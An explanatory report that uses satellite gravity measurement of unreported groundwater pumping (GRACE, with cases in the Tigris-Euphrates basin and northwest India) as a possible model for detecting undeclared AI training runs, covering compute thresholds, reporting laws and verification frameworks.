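# Satellite detection of unreported groundwater pumping as a precedent for finding undeclared AI training runs

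## Undeclared training runs and the case for looking to groundwater

An undeclared training run is a large computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model and that nobody has reported to the body entitled to a report. The developer may have hidden it, failed to report it by mistake, or not been covered by the rules because of a gap in them. Methods for finding such runs from outside are new and mostly theoretical, but hydrology may offer a model. Since 2002, satellites that measure small changes in the Earth's gravity have shown groundwater reserves shrinking in places where official records were partial, secret or wrong. The proposal for AI is likewise to compare an independent physical measurement with what people declare, and to investigate the difference. The measurement would have to be something other than gravity, because computing does not change a building's mass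 by any amount a satellite could detect. Only the method could carry over, and how much of it does is an open question.

### Training, inference and the size of a run

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the model batches of data, measures its errors, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs.

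The size of a run is usually stated in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers, such as a single multiplication, and the total for a run is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

People often confuse FLOP, a count of operations, with FLOP/s, a speed. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the most powerful systems of that year at about 10^25 FLOP.

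The H100, a data center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform up to about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs fall well short of that peak. At 40% of it, one H100 would need nearly 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. Each update to the weights uses results from all the chips, so they need very fast connections to one another and usually sit together in a data center. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the usual arrangement as hundreds or thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts frontier runs near hundreds of thousands of chips.

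Inference needs far less traffic between chips than training does. Shavit points out that once a model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Monitoring proposals therefore focus on training, the stage with the physical footprint that is hardest to avoid.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. A chip with three times the performance of an H100 counts as three. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so counts are comparable only if they use the same number format. Even then, two clusters with the same count can train at different speeds if one has slower connections between its chips.

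### Who must report a run

Governments want to know about large training runs because very capable models might help people build weapons of mass destruction or might escape human control. Under the rules in force at the end of 2026, governments learn less about these runs than one might expect.

The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to report training runs. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that the European Commission has under review. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that the model will meet it. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends. But the Act covers providers who place models on the EU market, so a developer elsewhere who keeps a model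 in-house can stay outside it. The Commission may also designate a model it was not notified about if it "becomes aware" of one, or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, but Article 52 provides no method for becoming aware of such models.

Three US states have passed similar AI safety laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares. All three apply to developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on July 6, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois law and New York's amended law take effect on January 1, 2027, though some of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028.

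Davis Wright Tremaine lists duties that include publishing a safety framework, issuing a transparency report before deploying a new model, and telling the state about critical safety incidents, but none requires developers to report a training run. California requires large developers to submit summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries would give the state some view of unreleased systems, but developers must submit them when they make an assessment, not when they train a model.

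*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims. Checking those claims is a different task from finding a training run the company never disclosed.

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The federal measures of 2026 mostly concern the release of models. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that Trump's June order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before releasing it. The September safety pact is voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026),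 in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in early December, all still proposals.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* discusses a fuller system, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before granting access. The Board adds that self-reporting still needs outside verification.

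Proposed treaties go further by limiting training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposals for international agreements or their verification, four of which specify compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22. They would also cap post-training (further training of an existing model) at 10^23. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the prohibition at 10^25. Miotti and colleagues, and separately Aguirre, would require a license above 10^25 and prohibit training above 10^27.

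The table below converts this thousandfold range into time, using the formula above and assuming that each chip achieves 40 percent of its peak speed.

| Total FLOP | Rule or proposal at this level | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Prohibition (Scher and colleagues) | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | EU notification; prohibition (Al Ramiah and colleagues); license (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
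| 10^26 | California, New York and Illinois laws | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 | Prohibition (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

The choice of limit largely determines how hard the search will be. A verifier enforcing a limit of 10^27 operations would look for someone with 100,000 chips and most of a year to use them. At 10^24, a thousand chips and a month are enough. Better algorithms also create pressure to lower the limits, because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect any fixed limit to cover less over time.

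### Unreported runs and unreported buildings

An undeclared training run may use chips that the authorities know about or chips that the company never reported, and the two cases call for quite different methods of detection. Baker and colleagues build this distinction into their framework for verifying AI agreements, in which organizations would declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. A cluster here means computing equipment under one entity's control, even if it is spread across many sites, and a large one has the power of thousands of high-end chips. The verifier must confirm that owners have accounted for the use of every declared cluster and that no undeclared cluster exists, whether in its own building or inside a declared data center.

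At a known site, verification is close to bookkeeping. The verifier can work out how much computing the chips could have done over a given period, subtract what the owner has reported, and ask the operator about the rest. The verifier may also have a right to install meters. If the site is unknown, someone has to find it first. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding sites becomes unworkable sooner than the other tasks as the limit falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

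Baker and colleagues reason that a rational cheat will take whichever route is less likely to be detected, so the system is roughly as good as the weaker of these two checks. A cheat could also combine the routes, with some unreported hours at a known site and a modest hidden cluster, each too small to matter alone. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this case, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the overall one.

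### The parallel with groundwater

An aquifer is a body of rock, sand or gravel that holds water in its pores and cracks and yields it to wells. Recharge is the water that seeps down to refill it, from rain, rivers and irrigated fields. Some water also leaves naturally, through springs and into streams. Depletion is a lasting fall in the amount stored, which occurs when pumping and natural outflow together exceed recharge for years on end. The account for any period is:

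depletion = pumping + natural outflow − recharge

Many wells have no meter, so pumping is often the unknown entry. If someone can measure depletion from outside and estimate the other two entries, they can calculate pumping and compare it with the official figure.

The proposed parallel has three steps. First, farmers, water agencies or a national ministry report how much water they take, as developers would report what they have trained. Second, an outside instrument measures something the reporting party does not control. A pair of gravity satellites does this for aquifers, and for AI the measurement might be of heat, electricity or the number of chips. Third, somebody investigates the difference. Analysts use the term "residual" for what remains of a measured total after they subtract every known part.

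A residual deserves some suspicion because it includes any errors in the estimates used to calculate it. Suppose an aquifer loses 5 cubic kilometers of water a year, with an estimated recharge of 8 and a natural outflow of 2. Pumping would then be 11, and if users report 7, 4 are missing. But if recharge was really 6, pumping was 9 and only 2 are missing. An error of about a quarter in the recharge estimate, which has nothing to do with the users, has doubled the apparent unreported pumping. Similarly, a verifier who misjudged a data center's ordinary workload would misjudge how much of its computing was undeclared.

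Comparisons of this type are also made in fields other than water. Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the official figures were exaggerated. Groundwater is the more interesting precedent because satellites measure it from orbit, without permission from anyone on the ground.

Groundwater monitoring is a better precedent for detecting unreported use of a known data center than for finding an unreported data center. Satellites reveal unexpected water loss from aquifers already known to exist. An unreported data center is more like an unregistered well, and finding one requires searching the surface.

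Whether the parallel holds depends on four questions, the first of which is whether the activity produces a signal at all. Pumping groundwater does, because it removes mass and so changes the gravitational field. Computing also produces a signal, because it turns electricity into heat, but many other activities produce heat too, so heat is less closely tied to AI training than changes in gravity are to pumping.

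Even if a training run produces a signal, the signal must be large enough to stand out. An aquifer's loss builds up over years and across thousands of wells, which makes it easier to detect. A training run may finish within a month and fit in one building, and it may fall below the detection floor, the size under which a method no longer finds runs reliably.

Everyone who pumps from an aquifer helps shrink it, and a regional total does not show which users are responsible. Attribution looks easier for AI because a data center has an address and an operator. But the operator may be renting its chips to someone else, and Baker and colleagues list how to divide blame between a cloud provider and its customer among the unsolved problems of verification.

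Finally, the discrepancy may not show a breach. An aquifer can shrink during a drought while every farmer keeps to the permitted amount. Similarly, a busy data center may be serving a finished model to customers, or training several models that each stay under the limit. Shavit observes that even at a known facility, a run meant to help society and one meant for crime look much the same, since both need identical hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Settling such a case requires records or an inspection, as well as a rule that the developer could have broken. A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP may oblige its developer to notify the Commission if the model is bound for the EU market. But if the same developer keeps the model inside a Californian company, none of the state duties that Davis Wright Tremaine lists requires a report of the run, so there would be no declaration to check a measurement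 against, however accurate the measurement.

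## How two satellites weigh groundwater

Satellites supply the depletion figure in the groundwater account by detecting a loss of mass. The Gravity Recovery and Climate Experiment (GRACE), a pair of satellites that the United States and Germany flew from 2002 to 2017, mapped changes in mass by their effect on gravity. A second pair, GRACE Follow-On (GRACE-FO), has continued the record since 2018. Analysts first use the distance between the two satellites to make a monthly map of mass. They then subtract all the water that is not groundwater, which introduces most of the uncertainty.

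### From distance to mass

The effect on gravity is tiny. A wide layer of water of depth h increases gravity at the Earth's surface by

Δg = 2πGρh

where G is the gravitational constant and ρ the density of water. For a layer 1 cm deep, this comes to about 4 × 10^-9 meters per second squared, or one part in 2.3 billion of normal gravity. A single satellite could not measure this with an instrument on board, because the satellite and everything in it fall together. With two satellites it becomes possible, since they pass over the same place at different moments and gravity pulls on them unequally.

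*GRACE-C* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes the next pair of satellites as flying one behind the other, about 220 km apart on average. As they approach a region with extra mass, the region pulls the leading satellite forward more strongly because it is closer, and the gap widens. Once the leader has passed over, the region pulls it back while still pulling the follower forward, and the gap narrows. When both have passed, the region pulls the follower back more strongly, and the gap returns to its earlier length. A region that has lost water produces the opposite pattern.

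GRACE used microwaves to measure changes in the distance between its two satellites to within a few micrometers. GRACE-FO also carries a laser instrument as a test. DLR expects the lasers on the next pair of satellites to measure these changes to within 200 to 300 picometers, roughly the size of an atom.

Thin air slows the satellites and sunlight pushes on them, so each one carries an accelerometer to measure these non-gravitational forces, and analysts remove their effect. The accelerometer on one of the GRACE-FO satellites has needed extra calibration since June 2018, according to Save (2025), in *GRACE-FO Science Operations Report*. The team therefore works out the forces on that satellite largely from its partner's readings, a procedure it calls a transplant. This is reasonable because the two fly through nearly the same air less than half a minute apart.

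Analysts then use a month of readings to map the Earth's gravity. They start from a model of the Earth's gravity, add the known effects of the Sun, the Moon, the tides and the shifting masses of air and ocean, and compute how the distance between the satellites should have varied. They adjust the model until the computed distances match the measured ones as closely as possible. The adjusted model is the gravity map for that month. It is a long list of coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern over the globe, from patterns as wide as the planet to patterns a few hundred kilometers across.

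The fit needs about a month of data because each orbit covers only a narrow track. The satellites circle the Earth about 15 times a day, passing close to both poles while the planet turns beneath them, and their tracks take hundreds of orbits to cover the globe densely enough.

The two satellites measure a few of the broadest patterns in Earth's gravity field poorly. Landerer, Eicker and colleagues (2026), in the *GRACE Follow-On Science Data System Newsletter*, recommend replacing two coefficients, one of which describes Earth's flattening at the poles, with values from laser ranging to other satellites.

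To convert gravity into mass, analysts subtract a long-term average and treat the remaining change as a thin layer at the surface. Over months, little except water, ice and air moves in such quantities, and the fit has already accounted for the air. (Rock also moves, for instance where land is still rising after the ice age, and this needs a correction of its own.) They state the result as equivalent water height, the depth of a layer of water with the same mass spread evenly over the region. For a layer 1 cm deep over 200,000 km²:

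0.01 m × 2 × 10^11 m² = 2 × 10^9 m³ = 2 km³

That is 2 billion metric tons of water. Removing that much in a year would take more than 2,000 wells, each pumping 30 liters a second day and night.

### The footprint and leakage

The smallest area the satellites can reliably measure on their own is roughly 200,000 km². In the March 2026 preprint *Water storage trends derived from the GRACE/-FO global gravity-based groundwater product (G3P)*, Hohensinn, Gou and colleagues put the effective resolution at about 300 to 500 km. A square 450 km on a side covers about 200,000 km², nearly the area of Great Britain.

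The limit comes mainly from altitude. Gravity patterns fade with height, and narrow ones fade much faster than broad ones. If R is the Earth's radius, H the altitude of the satellites and l the number of waves that fit around the globe, the share of a pattern's strength that remains at altitude is

(R / (R + H))^(l + 1)

The table applies this to GRACE-FO's altitude in May 2026, 449 km. A feature's width here is half a wavelength, or about 20,000 km divided by l.

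| Width of feature | l | Share of signal left at 449 km |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 20 | 24% |
| 500 km | 40 | 6% |
| 333 km | 60 | 1.6% |
| 200 km | 100 | 0.1% |

To recover a feature 200 km wide, analysts would have to magnify both the measured signal and its noise nearly a thousandfold. A lower orbit would help, but the denser air there would bring the satellites down sooner.

The satellites follow each other along a nearly north-south line, so they measure differences in gravity along that line much better than differences from east to west. As a result, unfiltered maps have long north-south stripes that are not caused by water. Analysts smooth the stripes away, which blurs the maps further.

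Blurring makes some mass appear on the wrong side of a border, a problem known as leakage. Suppose an aquifer of 100,000 km² loses 4 cm of water while the land around it loses none. On the map, the loss might appear as 2 cm over 200,000 km². The total is still 4 km³, but an analyst who adds up only what lies inside the aquifer's boundary will find half of it. Leakage can also make an aquifer look depleted when a nearby lake is shrinking.

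To make up for the loss, analysts multiply the smoothed signal by a scale factor. They can estimate the factor by applying the same filter to an artificial layer of water of known mass and checking how much of its mass remains. The factor is close to 1 for large regions. Voss, Famiglietti and colleagues (2013), in *Groundwater depletion in the Middle East from GRACE*, needed a factor of only 1.09 for a region almost four footprints in size, so their filter had removed about 8% of the signal. They also found that the neighboring Caspian Sea accounted for less than 1.5% of the trend. An aquifer smaller than one footprint needs a much larger factor, and the result then depends heavily on where in the region the analyst assumes the water was lost.

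The footprint therefore limits attribution as well as detection. A longer record does not remove this limit, because it reduces noise but not blurring.

### Subtracting everything that is not groundwater

A ton of snow pulls on a satellite as hard as a ton of groundwater beneath it, so the gravity map gives only the change in total water storage. Groundwater is the residual:

change in groundwater = change in total storage − change in snow − change in surface water − change in soil moisture

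Each term is a difference from its average over the study period, so the method measures the change in an aquifer's water but not how much is left.

Everything on the right-hand side except total storage has to come from another source. For snow and soil moisture, Voss and colleagues averaged three land surface models, which are computer simulations that use observed weather to calculate how much water stays in the soil, lies as snow, evaporates or runs off. For surface water they used altimetry, in which a satellite bounces radar pulses off a lake to find its level. Multiplying the change in level by the lake's average area gives the change in volume. The Global Gravity-based Groundwater Product (G3P), the data set that Hohensinn and colleagues analyze, uses different sources.

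| Term | Tigris-Euphrates calculation (2013) | G3P |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Average of three land surface models | Satellite snow products |
| Soil moisture | Average of three land surface models | Satellite readings of the surface, extended to a depth of 2 m |
| Surface water | Satellite altimetry of five lakes and reservoirs | Hydrological model covering lakes, rivers, wetlands and reservoirs |
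| Glaciers | Not subtracted | Global glacier data |

G3P replaces the models of soil moisture with observations, but satellites sense moisture only near the surface, so the moisture in the rest of the 2 meters still has to be calculated. Surface water estimates have instead moved from measurements of a few lakes to a model of all of them. Every set of sources so far has required some modeling in the subtraction.

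The terms must also have the same spatial resolution. A reservoir is a point on the map, but its gravity signal spreads over hundreds of kilometers. Subtracting the reservoir's water from the gravity data without smoothing it first would create a false groundwater gain at the reservoir and a false loss around it, or the opposite. The G3P team therefore applies a filter 250 km wide to all the terms it subtracts.

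### The Tigris-Euphrates calculation

Voss and colleagues applied the method to 753,960 km² of Turkey, Syria, Iraq and western Iran, along with Armenia and small parts of its neighbors. Governments there kept classified water records, and the researchers searched extensively but found no public ground measurements for the study period. They used 84 monthly gravity maps, from January 2003 to December 2009. For each term in the calculation, they removed the yearly cycle and fitted a straight line.

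| Component | Loss over seven years (km³) | Rate of loss (mm a year) | Error in the rate (mm a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 4.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Soil moisture | 16.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Surface water | 31.1 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| Groundwater, the residual | 91.3 | 17.3 | 2.1 |
| Total storage, from GRACE | 143.6 | 27.2 | 0.6 |

Subtracting the other water losses from the total leaves the groundwater loss: 27.2 − 5.9 − 3.1 − 0.9 = 17.3 mm a year. Over 753,960 km², that is 13.0 km³ a year, or 91.3 km³ in seven years. Groundwater accounted for 63% of all the water the region lost.

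Errors in separate estimates seldom all point the same way, so one adds their squares and takes the root, which is called adding in quadrature:

√(0.6² + 0.4² + 1.9² + 0.5²) = √4.38 ≈ 2.1 mm a year

Soil moisture contributes 3.61 of the 4.38 total squared error, or 82%, and the gravity measurement contributes 8%. Perfect satellites would reduce the error only from 2.1 to 2.0 mm a year, while perfect knowledge of soil moisture would reduce it to 0.9. A better instrument in orbit would therefore have barely improved this estimate, because most of the error came from the model of ordinary changes in soil moisture.

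The ± 2.1 also leaves out some possible errors in the soil moisture estimate. Its soil moisture component is the spread among the three models. Voss and colleagues justify this with an earlier comparison in which the spread was generally at least as large as the gap between the models and observations. But the spread would not include an error that all three models share, and none of them simulates irrigation, which wets the soil.

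The surface water term has a more obvious flaw because altimetry records were complete for only five water bodies. Voss and colleagues estimate that these account for about two-thirds of the actual change in surface water. If so, surface water fell by about 8.9 mm a year, and the calculated groundwater loss drops from 17.3 to 14.3 mm a year. This 3 mm correction is larger than the stated error. Voss and colleagues acknowledge that their groundwater figure may be too high for this reason, but they do not quantify the effect.

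A straight line also describes the change poorly. Groundwater rose by 4.9 ± 3.1 mm a year from 2003 to 2006, then fell by 34.0 ± 4.5 mm a year from 2007, when a drought began, to 2009. That is a gain of 14.7 km³ followed by a loss of 76.9 km³, or a net loss of about 62 km³, whereas the single line gives a loss of 91 km³. Lines fitted separately need not join up, so the two totals do not strictly contradict each other, but the difference shows how much an estimate of total depletion can depend on the choice of dates and curve.

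Voss and colleagues drew their boundary around an area where the global gravity data had already shown a strong downward trend. This is a sensible way to find a problem, but it makes the rate of loss per square kilometer look worse than it would for a river basin or country chosen beforehand. The region also spans several states, and the published figure is not broken down by state.

Part of the evidence that pumping, and not only drought, contributed to the 91 km³ loss is that land surface models, which include weather but no human water use, did not reproduce the fall in total storage after 2007. Voss and colleagues treat the gap between the models and the satellites as an indirect measure of depletion, but it is a rough one because the models also represent groundwater and reservoirs badly for reasons unrelated to pumping.

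Voss and colleagues cite better evidence of pumping, a report that the Iraqi government dug about 1,000 wells between 2007 and 2009. They think it highly likely that private citizens dug many more. This makes increased pumping a convincing explanation for a large part of the loss, but the calculation has no separate estimate of recharge, so it gives no figure for pumping. There was also no public official total to compare the result with.

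### Why a trend takes years to emerge

The satellites account for a small share of the error budget because the trend is estimated from many months of readings. Voss and colleagues put the error of a single monthly reading at 11.3 mm, or about 8.5 km³ over their region. Total storage was falling by 27.2 mm a year, or 2.3 mm a month, so the change from one month to the next was about a fifth of the error in either reading.

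The error shrinks quickly as the record lengthens, because there are more readings and because they lie further apart in time. For monthly readings with independent errors, the error in the fitted trend is approximately

monthly error / T^1.5

where T is the length of the record in years. With 11.3 mm a month, that gives 11.3 mm a year after one year, 2.2 after three and 0.6 after seven, the value that Voss and colleagues report.

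The formula assumes that each month's deviation is independent of the last, which is closer to true for instrument noise than for water. A wet year keeps an aquifer fuller for several years, and a run of dry years can look like permanent decline. If nine-tenths of each month's deviation carried over into the next, the error in the trend would be roughly four times as large. Hohensinn and colleagues warn that analysts who ignore this kind of persistence underestimate their errors and report trends that are not there, which in monitoring would be false positives. The seasonal cycle also makes the trend harder to detect, with swings of up to about 250 mm in some basins, where the trend is often under 20 mm a year.

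Hohensinn and colleagues analyzed records from April 2002 to September 2023 at 14,766 grid points. They fitted each record with a straight line, repeating seasonal waves, and a model of the leftover variation, which can carry over from one month to the next. They kept only the statistically significant trends.

*Continental water storage trends and budgets*, published in November 2026, puts statistically significant groundwater losses at about 103 km³ a year worldwide. Gains elsewhere, notably in Africa, reduce the net loss to about 27 km³. Relaxing the test to the 95% level enlarged the area with a detectable groundwater trend by 36% but raised the net loss by only 18%, so the global total depends little on the threshold, though results for individual places near it can change. Total water storage fell by about 183 km³ a year, compared with 145 in the study's preprint eight months earlier.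 The groundwater estimate was the same in both versions.

The method uses long records to find slow, sustained change, and it is nearly useless for short events. One month of heavy pumping would be a single point in the series. The maps take time to produce, and Landerer and colleagues, reporting on the state of the mission in May 2026, list maps only up to March. A search for training runs, which may last only weeks, will need a much faster signal.

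### The mission in 2026 and the search for sharper maps

*Towards 30-years of mass change observations* (Eicker, Wiese and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRACE-FO completed its planned five years in May 2023 and is now in an extended phase. Save describes thruster leaks that grew rapidly on both satellites in 2022. Since July 2023, operators have let the satellites drift further from their ideal pointing before correcting them, which has stopped the leaks from getting worse. Landerer, the mission's project scientist, told its science team in October 2025 that errors had risen only modestly even though high solar activity had thickened the upper atmosphere.

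By May 2026 that activity was declining. The satellites were then 215 km apart at an altitude of 448.8 km and sinking about 24 meters a day, according to Landerer and colleagues. In April the US team made its case to NASA for extending the mission to September 2029.

The successor, GRACE-Continuity (GRACE-C), is a project of NASA and DLR. It entered final assembly and testing after a review in December 2025, with launch planned for December 2028. GFZ, the German geoscience center in Potsdam that helps run the missions, writes in *GRACE-C* that at least six months of overlap is desirable, so that scientists can calibrate the new pair against the old one. If NASA grants the full extension and the launch is on time, they will have about nine. A delay of more than three months would reduce the overlap to less than six. No pair was flying for almost a year after GRACE ended in 2017, and that gap,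 together with shorter ones, leaves Hohensinn and colleagues with 225 monthly maps out of a possible 258.

GRACE-C's main instrument for measuring distance will be a laser. The maps will not sharpen in proportion to the laser's precision, because altitude, narrow tracks and imperfect models of tides and weather also limit resolution. A second pair of satellites flying at the same time on a different path would improve the maps more. The agenda in geodesy.science's *GRACE/GRACE-FO Science Team Meeting 2026* includes NGGM/MAGIC, a plan for a European pair to fly in an orbit tilted away from the poles while GRACE-C follows a polar one. The crossing tracks would supply the missing east-west information and cover the globe faster.

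Other researchers try to sharpen the existing maps by computation, which they call downscaling. They usually learn how the coarse gravity signal relates to finer data, such as rainfall or the output of a hydrological model, and then use the finer data to divide each footprint's total among smaller cells. GFZ's *Publications related to the GRACE Missions (no abstracts)* lists a 2026 paper by Gao, Zhang and colleagues on filling time gaps in maps of this type.

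The total still comes from the gravity measurements, but the pattern inside the footprint comes from the other data. If those data miss unrecorded wells, the sharpened map can show the loss in the wrong district. If an analyst includes official pumping figures among the inputs, the map is no longer an independent check on them.

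## What the satellites found and what official figures had said

The cases that gave satellite gravity data a reputation for catching groundwater losses that governments missed or concealed only partly support it. In northwest India, officials had known for years that the water table was falling, and their estimate of the deficit was probably close to right. In North China, the satellite estimate was more than three times the loss in an official bulletin, but the bulletin covered only some of the aquifers. Along the Tigris and Euphrates, governments published so little that there was no official figure to compare with the satellite estimate.

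### Northwest India

In August 2009 Matthew Rodell, a NASA hydrologist, and colleagues published a satellite estimate of groundwater loss in northwest India in *Nature*. They treated Punjab, Haryana, Rajasthan and Delhi as one region of about 438,000 km², a little over twice the satellites' footprint. Groundwater there fell by 4.0 ± 1.0 cm of equivalent water height a year, or 17.7 ± 4.5 km³. Between August 2002 and October 2008 the loss totaled 109 km³.

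In Scientific American's *Is Northwestern India's Breadbasket Running Out of Water?*, Rodell put the average fall in the water table at a foot (30 cm) a year. This is compatible with a loss of 4 cm of water a year, because water fills only the gaps between grains of sand and only part of it drains out. If the water that drains makes up 13% of the aquifer's volume, a 30 cm fall releases about 4 cm of water.

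Rodell's team attributed the groundwater loss to pumping because they could rule out the alternatives. Rainfall was slightly above normal, according to NASA's *Satellites Unlock Secret to Northern India's Vanishing Water*, so drought could not explain the loss. Melting Himalayan glaciers could account for at most 15% of the loss, even on the generous assumption that all the melt came from the 150 km of mountains nearest the region.

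Long, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Have GRACE satellites overestimated groundwater depletion in the Northwest India Aquifer?* that India's water ministry put yearly withdrawals 13.2 km³ above the available recharge. The satellite rate is 34% higher than that, though Dialogue Earth's *Groundwater levels dip alarmingly in north India* quotes a news story in *Nature* that put it around 20% above the official rate. To explain the difference, Rodell's team suggested that the government had underestimated pumping, or had overestimated how much irrigation water seeps back into the ground.

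Still, the ministry's deficit of 13.2 km³ a year is exactly the bottom of the satellite range (17.7 − 4.5), so the two estimates barely disagreed. The gap is smaller still as a share of total pumping. Scientific American reported that users drew nearly 63 km³ a year from the aquifer, against an official recharge of about 45. The 63 looks like the sum of the official recharge and the satellite loss, not a measurement at the wells. Adding the ministry's deficit to the recharge instead gives about 58. Even if the satellite estimate was exactly right and the whole error lay in pumping, officials had missed about 7% of the pumping.

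Part of that gap may come from the figures' different dates. The ministry's figure probably rests on its 2004 assessment, the latest one complete when Rodell's team wrote. The next assessment, the Central Ground Water Board's *Dynamic Ground Water Resources of India* (2011), describes conditions in March 2009. Its pumping estimates are 11% higher than in 2004 for Punjab and about 12% higher for Rajasthan, a combined rise of roughly 5 km³ a year. It estimates that Punjab pumped 34.66 km³ a year with 20.35 km³ available, and that Rajasthan pumped 14.52 km³ with 10.79 km³ available. The two states' combined deficit was 18.0 km³, more than the satellite estimate for the whole region, which also includes Haryana and Delhi.

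The Board's calculation may overstate the loss because it sets aside about 3.3 km³ of recharge in the two states for natural outflow, which shrinks as the water table falls. If outflow stopped, the deficit would be 14.8 km³. The satellite findings do not appear to have influenced the Board's 2011 figures. Although the figures were published two years after the *Nature* paper, the Board used broadly the same method as in 2004, which uses no satellite data.

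These official figures are estimates that officials make from counts of India's roughly 20 million wells and similar data, not declarations by the people who pump. The estimates can change a good deal for reasons unrelated to water. In the state of Uttarakhand, estimated pumping fell by about 24% between the two assessments, which the Board attributes to replacing projected numbers of wells with a census. Like the satellite figure, the Indian figure is an outside estimate, so it can be wrong without anyone having lied, whereas a developer who files a false report on a training run has lied.

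### What Indian officials already knew

Official Indian records were more detailed than NASA's announcement implied. The announcement stated that Indian ministry data had suggested overuse across the country but that "the regional rate of depletion was unknown". In *Survey on Declining Water Level* (2004), a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, the water minister reported on about 15,000 monitoring stations. Between 1994 and 2003, the water level had fallen by more than 4 meters in parts of 8 districts in Punjab, 15 in Haryana, 25 in Rajasthan and 4 in Delhi.

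Punjab's own records go back further. Karam Singh of the Punjab State Farmers Commission cites state agriculture department figures showing that the share of area with a water table deeper than 10 meters grew from 3.7% in 1973 to 84.6% in 2004. Officials call a block, an administrative unit of several villages, over-exploited if pumping exceeds available recharge and the water level shows a significant long-term decline. According to *Groundwater Resources in the Indian Punjab*, 53% of the state's blocks were over-exploited in 2000 and 75% in 2004.

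National planners also knew about the overuse. The Planning Commission's *Ground Water Management and Ownership* (2007) counted 839 over-exploited units out of 5,723 nationwide and concluded that several states were already drawing more groundwater than rain replaces. It partly blamed the law, which let landowners pump without limit from beneath their own land.

The satellites provided one number for the whole region without relying on the ministry's wells, its census or its assumptions about recharge. This was a useful check on the official account, and the two agreed on the direction of the change and roughly on its size.

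### The dispute over the Indian rate

A second satellite estimate followed within weeks. *Dwindling groundwater resources in northern India, from satellite gravity observations* (Tiwari, Wahr and Swenson, 2009) covered a much larger area, about 2.7 million km² from Afghanistan to Bangladesh, and found a loss of 54 km³ a year. Richard Taylor, a hydrologist at University College London, thought this might be too high because the researchers had few ground observations to compare it with. "Satellite data alone are insufficient and can give erroneous results," he said in *NASA Satellites Track Vanishing Groundwater* (Ravilious, 2010).

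Taylor was criticizing Tiwari's estimate, not Rodell's, and he offered no figure of his own. He also called the satellites an immensely useful tool for combining borehole readings into a regional picture. Tiwari later told Dialogue Earth that his team had since compiled well data, which showed a similar trend.

India's Central Ground Water Board raised a different objection in the minister's answer *Decline in Ground Water* (2013). It argued that the coarse resolution of the gravity data limits their use for studying groundwater, while its own estimates rest on field data and show variation at smaller scales. The ministry repeated this almost word for word in a 2016 reply, reproduced in Business Standard's *Under Ground Water Level*. The objection is right about location, since a single figure for Punjab and the Thar Desert together is of little use to someone deciding where to stop new wells.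 It also bears on the regional total, because Long and colleagues found that blurring in the gravity data affects the total as well as the pattern of the loss.

They argue that Rodell's team overcorrected for the signal that smoothing removes. After smoothing, the satellites show a groundwater loss of only 1.9 cm a year in the region, and Rodell's team multiplied the smoothed signal by about 1.95 to restore the rest. This scale factor assumed that the region was losing water and its surroundings were not. But aquifers in Pakistan and western Uttar Pradesh were shrinking too, and smoothing had already spread some of their loss into the region, so the factor magnified that loss along with the region's own.

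Long and colleagues tested this with a simulated case where they knew the true loss. A global hydrological model showed groundwater losses of 6.7 cm a year in the region and further losses around it. Smoothing reduced the regional figure to 4.8 cm, so the correct scaling factor would have been 1.4. Their estimate of the original loss was 12.2 cm, nearly double the true value, when they assumed that all of it lay inside the region, and 6.8 cm when they allowed for losses in the surrounding areas.

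They then applied the better method, constrained forward modeling, to the real data. The analyst starts with a trial map of the loss, smooths it in the same way as the satellite data, compares the two, and adds the difference back to the trial map. They repeated this 500 times. The method is constrained because the analyst corrects the map only where other evidence, here the hydrological model, shows depletion.

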